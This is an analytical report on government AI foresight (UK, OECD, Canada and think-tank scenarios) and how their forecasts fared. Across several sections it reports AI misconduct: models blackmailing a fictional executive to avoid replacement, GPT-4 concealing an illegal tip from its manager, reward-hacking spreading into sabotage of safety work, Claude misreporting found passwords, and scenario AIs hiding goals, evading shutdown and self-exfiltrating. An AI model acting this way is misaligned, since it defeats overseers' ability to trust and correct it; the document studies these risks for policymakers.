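| Criminals use AI for more frequent and sophisticated fraud, abuse images and other crimes | Highly likely (80–90%) | Happened |
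| Criminals use AI to create novel malware | "Less likely", with no range | A few cases |
| The need for physical supplies still hinders sophisticated terrorist attacks | Almost certain | Probably right |
| Digital risks are the most likely and most harmful | None given | Probably right |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None given | Doubtful |
| Physical risks rise as AI enters more infrastructure | Likely (55–75%) | Unclear |
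| AI speeds up fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Either result would fit |
| Governments lack full insight into companies' progress | Highly likely | Right |
| The race to build the best models intensifies | Almost certain | Happened |
| Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certain | Too vague to fail |

The forecast about hacking came closest to being wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, which made the hacking mostly but not fully automated. People chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each operation. Claude also claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers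 thought Anthropic had given too little evidence for outsiders to check.

Open-source models also came close to the leading models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best released model on several tests of mathematics and coding. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind the leaders on average. The British forecast was still correct, but a three-month lag leaves a government very little time to prepare before anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities.

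The evidence on crime is stronger. In early 2024 a worker at the engineering firm Arup's Hong Kong office paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal with little apparent skill who had used Claude to write ransomware and sell it. This case supports the forecast about less skilled attackers and counts slightly against the one about malware.

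The forecast about physical attacks is harder to judge, because the absence of an attack proves little. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but he used fireworks and fuel, which fits the British view that materials were still an obstacle. But in May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help somebody make biological or chemical weapons.

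The Alan Turing Institute studied 2024 elections in several countries and found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed a result. Effects on trust may be slower and harder to measure, so this doesn't settle whether political risks had caught up with digital ones. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 paid close attention to deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

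The paper omitted the risk that chatbots could harm vulnerable users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, but by then several families had sued OpenAI or a competitor. The officials could have anticipated this risk, since newspapers reported in March 2023 that a Belgian man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

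This is a good record, although many of the forecasts were easy. In October 2023, it took little insight to be almost certain that companies would release better models. The two forecasts about open-source models and hacking were more informative because knowledgeable people disagreed about them. If we take the midpoint of each range as the officials' estimate, their Brier scores are 0.15² ≈ 0.02 and 0.3² = 0.09, both well below the 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower is better). Two questions are far too few to show skill, but we can't calculate comparable scores for the American scenarios.

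### What the intelligence view added, and what it missed

The British paper added no new type of risk. It sorted threats into the digital, physical and political domains that Brundage and 25 co-authors had used in 2018. Its final warning, that public anxiety might keep people from AI's benefits, also appears in GO-Science's paper for the same summit. It was more useful on practical limits, because an analyst who knows how terrorists work will ask where they would get the materials, and testing a model's knowledge of pathogens may reveal little about that.

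The American series had a clear advantage over the safety research of its day in its attention to how states behave in a crisis. The 2017 Orbits scenario gave officials a believable path from useful military AI to nuclear war, while much of that research was about a single powerful system with the wrong goal. Scharre's work shows that the idea was not new, but the council brought it to people who might have to handle such a crisis.

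The British paper excluded military risks, which belong more naturally to the Ministry of Defence. The September 2024 edition of the ministry's *Global Strategic Trends* looks ahead to 2055. The ministry named "technological advances and connectivity" as one of six drivers of change, with others such as demographic pressure and competition between powers. Like the American council, it treated AI as part of a broader technological trend rather than a separate driver.

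Analysts who look for hostile people can also miss harm that nobody intends. In December 2023, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute warned that officials and companies might damage national security by trusting AI too much or adopting it for fear of missing out (UKAuthority, *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*). The British paper included insecure use and "mishap" but gave most of its space to attackers.

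It left loss of control to the UK Government's companion discussion paper. This mattered little over a two-year horizon, because the clearest evidence by the end of 2025 came from experiments, not real incidents. In one experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. *Global Trends* looked 20 years ahead, so it needed much more than two words about runaway AI.

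The series also contained little on whether a race between states makes AI less safe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled such a race in 2013. In their model, each team has a skill level c and chooses a level of care s from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose two teams each see no value in a safe AI built by the other. If they know each other's skill, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. With skills of 0.7 and 0.5, it can choose a care level of s = 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If skills are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent. It drops to 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own.

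This result is awkward for intelligence services, whose job includes finding out how far ahead a rival is. The model is very simple, and even within it a large, known lead is reassuring. In 1961, for example, American satellite photographs helped to show that a feared Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. But whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer matters to any government that thinks it is in one. In 2021 the council did note that countries in a hurry might adopt technologies before they understood them, but the danger it named was that they would waste their money or fall behind.

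## What did the OECD and other governments add?

The OECD asked experts to score AI risks one by one, and later wrote scenarios that describe AI's progress in terms of human abilities. Canada's foresight unit compared AI with the other problems a government might face. This work helped with two questions that the British scenarios of 2023 had left open, which risks deserve attention first and how fast AI might improve, but it found no new type of danger.

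### How the OECD scored the risks

The OECD announced its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. Its chairs were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known safety researchers; Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM; and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. The organisation was already interested in extreme risks, and the OECD (2023) notes of a closed workshop with AI technologists mention a project by its foresight unit on "emerging global existential risks".

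According to the OECD (2024) notes of the group's second meeting, staff drew up a list of 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions) from research, earlier events and members' comments. From August 2023, members scored each item from 0 to 10 for "importance" and "actionability". Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given its likelihood and effects. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will.

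Staff also calculated the variance of the scores, which measures how much the experts disagreed. If five experts all give a risk 6, the average is 6 and the variance is 0. If their scores are 10, 10, 6, 2 and 2, the average is still 6 but the variance is 12.8. An official who saw only the average would not know that the second group disagreed.

The staff then plotted items by importance and actionability and named the four corners of the chart. They first called items that scored high on both "low-hanging fruit" and items that scored low on both "not worth it". They later changed these labels to "policy opportunities" and "not high priority".

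The group had more than 65 members by June 2024, so if only members took part, the results come from a few dozen answers. That is enough to show what the group thought, but small differences between average scores would mean little.

Selecting risks partly by actionability can leave out a serious one. Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's foresight unit used the early results to sketch good and bad futures for the group to discuss. He drew on the most important fifth of the items, about 26 of the 131, but only on those in the top half of the actionability scale. A risk with 9.5 for importance and 4 for actionability would not have qualified. Loss of control could easily get such scores, since nobody has a reliable technical fix for it. Members noticed the general problem and asked the staff to explain that a low actionability score meant an item was difficult, not unimportant.

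### Did a mixed group choose different risks?

The group's November 2024 report listed ten priority risks. Several come directly from the risks that safety researchers usually list, such as those in the 2023 overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside.

| OECD's priority risk | Place in the 2023 overview |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyberattacks | Part of the military arms race |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Under malicious use |
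| Races that put speed before safety | One of the four main classes |
| Misaligned objectives | Under rogue AI |
| Excessive concentration of power | Under malicious use |
| Disasters in critical systems | Partly, under organisational accidents |
| Invasive surveillance | Partly, as a tool of concentrated power |
| Governments that can't keep up | No class of its own |
| Opacity and lack of accountability | No class of its own |
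| Greater inequality | No class of its own |

The last three are standard subjects in AI ethics and public administration. The OECD's ten headings don't include bioterrorism, which came first in the safety researchers' overview, or mass unemployment, to which GO-Science had given a whole scenario. The OECD dealt with unemployment under policy, advising governments to prepare workers for disruption.

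So the group did choose differently, though its numbering of the risks from one to ten is not evidence of a ranking. *AI's potential futures*, the OECD's summary of the report, numbers the risks without claiming that the first scored highest.

The mix of members is only one possible reason for the difference. The definition of importance may also have mattered, because it combined likelihood with size, so a frequent, moderate harm could score as high as a very unlikely catastrophe. Some members thought the survey was biased in favour of safety, arguing that people give high scores to things they already know and that AI safety is something people can grasp. If they were right, a survey without that bias would have produced a list even further from the safety researchers' own.

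MIT's later and larger survey of 24 risks has a similar difficulty. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum summary by the study's team, reports that the 272 experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if present trends continue. But the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. One very bad cyberattack might meet the financial threshold, so it isn't surprising that everyday and extreme risks end up side by side.

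The OECD also made misaligned objectives, one of the safety community's main ideas, sound milder. Its example was an AI that screens job applications and copies the discrimination in a company's past hiring. This is a fair example, because the system imitates old decisions when it should be finding good candidates, but the employer can discover the fault and replace the system. Safety researchers worry most about a system capable enough to hide the fault or resist correction, which the OECD covered with a brief mention of "possible catastrophic consequences". A minister who remembered only the hiring example would probably fund bias audits and overlook this more serious risk.

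The summary describes all ten risks as "present today", which is odd for a report about the future. This supports the members who complained that people find it hard to think beyond what they know.

The report's policy half was a more distinctive contribution, and officials can use it immediately. GO-Science had left new policies out of its scenarios, but the OECD recommended ten, including clear rules on who is liable for harm, bans on certain uses, compulsory disclosure and more money for safety research. The OECD also reviewed what governments were already doing, and its staff set out the remaining gaps.

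### From a list of risks to rates of progress

Members at the June 2024 meeting disagreed at length about artificial general intelligence (OECD, 2024). Several wanted to ask what governments should do if it arrived by 2027. Others thought the subject already got too much attention, and one said that big technology companies often drove such discussions to help them raise money. Another member suggested scenarios about "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically but old faults, such as made-up facts, remain.

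That November, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, presented a draft of the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. According to the OECD (2025) notes, one of its findings was that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. If so, a better list of risks won't settle the argument, because two people can agree about what a superhuman system might do and still disagree about whether a government should spend money on it this year. The discussion settled on two kinds of scenario for the group's future work, one about how AI's capabilities might develop and the other about how AI might affect particular fields, such as health, education or energy.

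In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues published the OECD's four capability scenarios, which differ in how far AI advances by 2030 and in how much work people still do.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, though not reliably | Give detailed instructions and check the results |
| Progress Slows | Well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days | Define the task and review important decisions |
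| Progress Continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a person a month | Set the general direction and the limits |
| Progress Accelerates | Mental work at or above human level, guided by goals it can revise | Work alongside it where necessary |

Even in the last scenario, robots do worse than people at most physical jobs unless somebody has built them for that particular job.

The team made the scenarios more exact by using nine indicators that the OECD had developed with AI researchers and psychologists. Six concern mental and social abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (the ability to judge one's own reasoning), and a combined measure of knowledge, learning and memory. The other three are vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence (acting independently in a natural environment). Each indicator has five levels, and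 level 5 is human performance. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

The indicators let the team describe AI that is excellent in some ways and poor in others. The team's eight variations include "Forgetful AI", "Socially-Limited AI" and "Digital-Only AI", which closely resemble the mediocre futures proposed in 2024. For a ministry with a narrow question, these variations are probably more useful than the four main scenarios. Someone who plans the training of care workers, for example, needs to know whether AI can lift a patient, and she can't learn that from a single figure for general progress.

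The scale's weakness is that it stops at human level, so it can't show how far the superintelligence variation exceeds the artificial general intelligence one. That difference matters a great deal for research on loss of control, because people may be able to restrain a system about as clever as they are but fail to restrain one that is much cleverer.

### Is each rate of progress plausible?

Hobbs and colleagues gave different kinds of reasons for taking the four scenarios seriously. For a stall, they cited researchers who think that AI models mainly memorise and blend what they have read, and so may reach a ceiling, though other researchers dispute this. They also pointed out that "scaling laws", the regular improvements that come from larger models and more data, are only patterns in past results. For a slowdown, the best evidence was that developers can most easily train models to reason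 about problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and the gains seem to carry over less well to other work.

The case for continued progress comes from measurements showing that the computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Published estimates suggest that by 2030 a company could use 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, after which electricity may become the main limit. At a fourfold increase a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 6.6 years, so the estimate is consistent with the trend.

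Better methods also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a fixed amount of computing power went 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as far each year. If both trends continued independently, the effective increase would be about 4 × 2.8 ≈ 11 times a year. But researchers may need large experiments to find better methods, in which case a power shortage would slow both trends.

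An acceleration would depend mostly on AI that helps to build better AI. Trials of AI tools for programming have had mixed results. Programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks in one set of trials and finished about 30% faster in another trial. In a third, AI tools slowed experienced developers by roughly 20%, although the developers believed they had worked faster.

All this shows that four outcomes are possible, not that they deserve equal attention. The OECD had tried to do better. In 2024 its foresight unit worked with the forecasting company Hypermind on an exercise in which AI experts and forecasters with good track records would estimate the probabilities of the benefits and risks that the expert group had identified. Even rough estimates would have helped a minister choose among the four rates.

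The study's evidence ends in October 2025, and its scenario in which progress stalls at about that year's level was soon out of date. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The study uses this measure, which had doubled about every seven months. METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at roughly three hours. In May 2026 it put an Anthropic model, which it had tested in March, at 16 hours or more. That is about a fivefold increase in seven months, compared with the doubling expected from the older trend. Progress may still stall before 2030, but at a level above that of 2025.

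### One set of experts, two reports

The OECD study also contributed to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, the successor to the draft that Bengio had shown the expert group. A note on the page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the study as a contribution of "empirical foresight" to the safety report. The safety report, published in the same month, likewise presented governments with three possibilities for progress to 2030: it might slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.

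Hobbs and colleagues in turn had help from the safety report's writing team. They thanked Bengio and five members of the team, including Carina Prunkl, who had warned in 2020 against dividing AI problems into near-term and long-term ones. Russell also contributed.

This overlap probably improved both documents, but a government that finds the same range of futures in both shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. It's also harder to tell whether officials or safety researchers had an idea first, because by 2024 they were often in the same meetings.

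### AI among Canada's other troubles

Policy Horizons Canada's 2024 report *Disruptions on the Horizon* instead compared AI with other things that might go wrong. It identified 35 possible disruptions and surveyed more than 500 people inside and outside government about the likelihood and impact of each. A world in which people can no longer tell what is true, partly because of AI-generated content, ranked first. The top ten also included cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure and "Artificial intelligence runs wild".

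The last description is mostly about society, although its title suggests loss of control. In it, AI spreads faster than governments can regulate it, competition encourages companies to cut corners, and people don't know where others are using AI. The Canadian team was worried about bias, loss of privacy and manipulation, all of which can happen even when every system works as its owner intends. An official who saw only the title in a chart might think hundreds of respondents had endorsed the safety researchers' main fear.

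The longer list also included homemade bioweapons and a civil war in the United States as separate disruptions. Putting AI next to ecosystem collapse and overwhelmed emergency services let the Canadians ask what happens when several disruptions arrive together. This is useful because a government will find it harder to run an evacuation if the public no longer trusts the information it receives. Scenarios about AI alone tend to pay little attention to the world's other problems.

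The method is less reliable for unfamiliar risks, so the scores for them deserve less confidence. Most respondents could draw on experience to rate a strained hospital system, but nobody has experience of an AI that resists being switched off.

### Two exercises from outside government

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five AI scenarios in *The future of AI* in July 2025. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automating AI research produces rapid gains and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings, which show how one event can lead to different outcomes in the same world.

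The scenario "Plateau" starts much like the OECD's stalled future. Companies run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and the leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, the run disappoints, share prices fall, and people get on with using cheap, modest AI. In the second, the run works, and a rival soon releases a similar open-weight model with safeguards meant to survive tampering. By December, outsiders have removed them. Hackers then attack so many small companies and local governments that many can't cope.

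CFG was willing to show governments making mistakes. In its story, European ministers ignore calls for regulation because open models are useful in public services. Large powers tolerate hackers who attack their rivals. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China hurriedly pass laws against openly publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The OECD's figures can be used to test that law. In CFG's story, the largest public models of mid-2026 used more than 10²⁷ calculations. If the computing power needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold reduction takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. By autumn 2028, a developer could therefore legally publish a model as good as one trained with 10²⁷ calculations in mid-2026. The dangerous model in the story is newer, and efficiency might improve more slowly in a plateau, so the law would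 work for somewhat longer. Lawmakers would still need to lower the limit every year or use a different test.

The second exercise, the Centre for International Governance Innovation's workshop on AI and national security, is only partly independent, because Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted it. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who helped to summarise the workshop, had also led the OECD's foresight unit. According to the OECD notes, he spoke in that role at the OECD's closed workshop on AI risks.

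### What official authorship changes

The clearest effect is on who gets blamed. The OECD's ten risks include governments that can't keep up and surveillance that leads to authoritarian misuse, so its staff were willing to criticise governments in general. CFG named the powers involved and described what they did wrong. The OECD had a practical reason for caution, since delegates from its member countries reviewed the 2024 report before publication. Nine national delegations, including those of India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, commented on the 2026 study. A staff member who wrote that one of these countries would ignore attacks on its rivals could expect its delegation to object.

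The expert group met under the Chatham House Rule, under which officials can speak more frankly because people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In 2024, its chairs and staff suggested that formal OECD publications should cover subjects on which members agreed, while blog posts and working papers could explore the rest. This lets staff publish on disputed subjects, but it gives the least official standing to the questions on which governments most need help, such as whether people could lose control of AI. One expert proposed publishing the range of opinions where there was no consensus. That seems a better solution, and the 2023 survey had already collected the data for it.

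Canada's report suggests that not all official authors are timid. It lists a civil war in a neighbouring country among the things to prepare for, which few think tanks would do, and its top ten includes "Billionaires run the world". Policy Horizons Canada needed no foreign government's approval. This small sample suggests that having to satisfy many governments at once restrains authors more than working for a government does.

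Independent authors also have interests. CFG wrote for European policymakers, warned about the EU's dependence on foreign suppliers, and told readers that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". That is a prediction, and CFG built it into its scenarios before anyone could test a policy against them. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, kept a scenario in which the technology barely improves, though people still find new uses for it. The Government Office for Science included a similar scenario, "Slow Burn", in the British rewrite of June 2026.

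## What changed when the UK rewrote its scenarios in 2026?

The British government published new AI scenarios on 15 June 2026, a little over a year after it released the old ones in full. Staff at the Government Office for Science had rewritten all five stories and the evidence behind them, though the office called the new scenarios an updated version. They worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts gave advice or reviewed drafts.

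The 2026 scenarios are much more explicit about loss of control, and for the first time they include a future that goes fairly well. They also give far more space to what happens to a rich country that relies on advanced AI but doesn't own the companies that build it, a problem that safety researchers have seldom made central to their work.

### Six uncertainties and three speeds

The Government Office for Science kept most of its 2023 method. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because a country can use a lot of AI without losing many jobs, which raised the number of critical uncertainties from five to six. The other four are capability, distribution and model access, security, and global cooperation. The team scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest outcome it thought plausible for 2030 and 5 is the highest, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially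 better than that of 2026.

Six uncertainties with two extremes each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, twice as many as before. Unlike for the 2023 set, GO-Science did not say how many passed its checks. The new scenarios look more like revisions than the result of a fresh search, since four of the five have a named predecessor.

The team grouped the scenarios by how fast AI improves. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most mental tasks. If progress accelerates sharply, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

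The middle speed may be slower than its name suggests. GO-Science cited METR's estimates of task length, which rose 180-fold from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every three months. In an annex, GO-Science used a slower doubling time of seven months. Even at that pace, models would reach tasks of a working month (160 hours) in spring 2028, after log₂(160/12) ≈ 3.7 doublings. In one of the two scenarios with continued progress, AI reaches that level only in 2029.

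The caution is reasonable because METR measures tidy software tasks and requires success only half the time, a much lower standard than the rare errors GO-Science had in mind would imply. But an official who works on software or cybersecurity should probably treat the middle trajectory as a low estimate of what "continued" progress would bring.

### The five futures

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power is scarce, the design of current models limits them and good data on specialised work is lacking. AI companies' share prices fall. AI writes nearly all software, but people still check its work and seldom let it act alone. Populist parties campaign against AI.

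In Open Frontier, AI has the same abilities, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and businesses choose them because they are cheap. China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe. Criminals and hostile states run automated cyberattacks that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown.

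Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of capability, with AI that can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, firms mostly use AI to produce more, people stay involved in most decisions, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. At that rate, displacing one worker in ten would raise unemployment by five percentage points.

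In the Take-Off scenario, AI speeds up its own development, surpasses experts from 2029 and hides goals that nobody meant to give it.

These are the scores that the Government Office for Science printed in the section headings:

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
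| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The office also drew each scenario as a six-pointed chart and described the charts in words for people who can't see them. Some descriptions give different scores from the scenario headings. For Slow Burn, security is 4 in the heading but around 5 in the description, which also puts displacement just above 0 on a scale that should start at 1. For Augmented Growth, cooperation is 5 in the heading but around 4 in the description. Open Frontier has smaller differences, and the other two scenarios match. The descriptions are approximate, so the headings are the safer source.

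The two pairs of scenarios that share a capability level usefully show officials that the same technology can lead to very different societies. Take-Off has no such counterpart, so nobody can use the set to explore what Britain should do if AI advances just as fast but stays under control. A hurried reader might also conclude that very fast progress always produces a rogue system.

### What survived from 2023

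In Annex C, the Government Office for Science matched each new scenario with its closest predecessor and explained some of the changed scores. A comparison with the old scores shows a few more changes.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Changes that Annex C explains | Other changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Wider access, adoption from 2 to 1 | None |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Capability from 3 to 1, more opportunities | None |
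| Augmented Growth | None | New, in place of Unpredictable Advanced AI | |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Capability from 4 to 3, safety from 5 to 4 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 5 to 4 |

Annex C gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, but the heading gives it as 3. The scores are also hard to compare across the two sets, because a 4 for capability in 2023 described fairly narrow systems that companies built for particular jobs, while a 3 in 2026 describes AI that can replace most remote workers.

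Some changes correct faults in the old scores, such as the restrictive access score for AI Disappoints and the high safety score for Knife Edge.

The second fix made the decision much easier than it would be for a real minister. Knife Edge ended before anyone knew whether the researchers' fears were justified, so an official had to decide what to do about a useful system that might be dangerous. In Take-Off, GO-Science tells the reader that the system is deceiving people, which a real minister wouldn't know.

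GO-Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. This removed the only scenario in which everyone had access to the most capable AI. In the new set, the scenario with the widest access has the lowest capability, and in Take-Off the leading developers have stopped publishing their models' parameters. Yet according to the office's own evidence, open-weight models were only about three months behind closed ones, and the gap had narrowed despite rapid progress. In Transformation Economy the gap has grown to around 18 months. That might happen, but officials who doubt it now have no scenario to use.

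Two smaller subjects also disappeared. Slow Burn leaves out unlabelled AI, which was the old scenarios' best candidate for a new risk mechanism. The key findings no longer include biased decisions, although the Government Office for Science had put measures against bias first in its 2023 list of actions worth taking in any future.

### Why add a good future?

The Government Office for Science left favourable futures out of the 2023 set so that the scenarios would not include British policy. In 2026 it said it had added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

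Adding Augmented Growth fixes a problem with the old set of scenarios by letting officials see the benefits that could be lost to an overcautious rule. In this scenario, a rule that delays new models might also delay better medical treatment and rising wages. GO-Science thought the economy in it could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year.

However, the office's original worry was justified. In the story, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so its government presumably helped write the standards and signed up to them. The scenario therefore includes a British policy, although the set is supposed to contain none. An official who tests a plan for international standards against this scenario will find such standards already in place.

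The good outcome also depends partly on misfortune. Governments cooperate because earlier accidents and attacks frightened them, and a shortage of computing power helps protect jobs by limiting how much work firms can automate. Ministers who want more data centres therefore face an awkward choice, because more computing power would let hospitals and businesses use AI more widely but would also remove one of the things that gives workers time to adjust.

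### One score for two problems

The uncertainty that GO-Science called "safety" in 2023 is now called "security". Its scale covers both whether people can control AI and how much harm they do with it. At the low end, AI systems evade human control and criminals use them to do severe and widespread damage. At the high end, systems do what their operators intend, and misuse is less frequent and less severe.

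Suppose one company sells an AI that does exactly what its user asks, even if the user wants to rob pensioners. Anyone can download it, and thousands of criminals do. A second company has built an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, but keeps it in a guarded building where only a few honest employees can use it. If control and protection against misuse had separate scores, the first system might get 5 and 1, and the second 1 and 5. Averaging the scores gives both systems a 3, and taking the lower score gives both a 1.

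Policing and limits on access would help with the first system but do little about the second, whose developer needs to find out what it is trying to do and perhaps switch it off. Limiting access could even make matters worse, because independent researchers would have less chance to discover the problem.

No formula would solve this problem, because two five-point scores can form 25 pairs, and each value of a single five-point score has to represent five of those pairs on average.

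Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4. In Slow Burn, AI agents still surprise their operators by deleting emails, but defences mostly keep up with attackers. In Transformation Economy, systems generally act as intended, but serious incidents of malicious use continue. Take-Off scores 1 mainly because its AI system has hidden goals, even though the system's safeguards are hard to bypass and its developers guard it closely.

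Using "security" changed the subject as well as the title, although the Government Office for Science presented it as a change of title that made the context clearer. The 2023 team had listed criminal misuse under the use of AI, not under safety. But the old scores already mixed misuse and safety somewhat. The "Wild West" scenario scored 2 for safety even though, according to the Office, mainstream companies had relatively effective safety systems and the main difficulty was misuse.

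One argument for using a single axis is that a seventh uncertainty would double the number of combinations to 128. Another is that the two problems sometimes overlap, as when an attacker hijacks an agent or steals a model that nobody can control. The annex also has separate sections on alignment, control, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and malicious use, so an official can ignore the single score and ask about each of the four in turn.

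### Where Take-Off came from

Take-Off starts with AI that does AI research. Each generation helps to build the next, and the research accelerates dramatically. The main objection is that some parts of research can't be hurried. If experiments that need scarce chips take up a tenth of a project's time, automating everything else can make the project at most ten times faster. GO-Science included this view too, in its middle trajectory, where AI research reaches diminishing returns because computing power and data run short.

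The leading system then acquires goals by accident during training. This is closer than GO-Science's 2023 misalignment route to what safety researchers had been writing about for years. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named the problem "deceptive alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). If a system understands that developers would change its unintended goal if they knew about it, it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. Bostrom had described a similar "treacherous turn" in 2014.

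Repeated testing can still miss a deceptive system. If the system gives itself away in one test out of 100, 100 independent tests have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent chance of catching it. In Take-Off, people see warning signs, including a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, the repairs seem to work, and nobody wants to fall behind China, so the system ends up in control of critical services.

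Much of this resembles *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. OpenBrain's AI hides its goals and sabotages research that might expose them. A memo about the AI's misalignment leaks to the press, and a committee must choose between slowing down and racing on. In the ending where the committee chooses to race, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

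GO-Science set the breakthrough two years later and ended its story in 2030, when the disaster is still only a possibility. A short outlook to 2040 mentions an existential threat as the most extreme outcome. GO-Science also wrote much more about wages, companionship and alliances, which concern more departments than the details of model training do.

The Government Office for Science does not list *AI 2027* among its references. The leaked memo is the most suspicious similarity, but leaks are a common device in fiction, and a real leaked memo from Google had featured in the office's 2023 research. AISI staff very probably knew *AI 2027*, which people in the field discussed widely. Both teams could also have built their stories from the same older ideas, so the resemblance can't show whether one copied the other.

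The works that GO-Science did cite come largely from the safety community and AI companies. They include a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on why alignment may be a fundamental problem, several papers on why systems might seek power, and AISI's work on automated research. In one of the cited experiments, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader, and it acted on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager. In another, Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety work.

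These experiments make parts of the story more credible, since models have deceived people and undermined oversight without anyone telling them to. But the experiments took place in artificial settings, and none involved a system that kept a secret goal for years while running a country's infrastructure. GO-Science acknowledged this uncertainty in its annex, writing that existing alignment and monitoring methods might prove adequate.

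### Losing influence without a rogue system

People can also lose control when AI does what they ask. In Transformation Economy, managers still approve the big decisions, but they overrule AI less and less often. The Government Office for Science expected people to become "increasingly disempowered" after 2030, even if the systems remained secure.

The fullest account of this risk is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to influence them. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, as each company or government makes the choice that seems efficient at the time.

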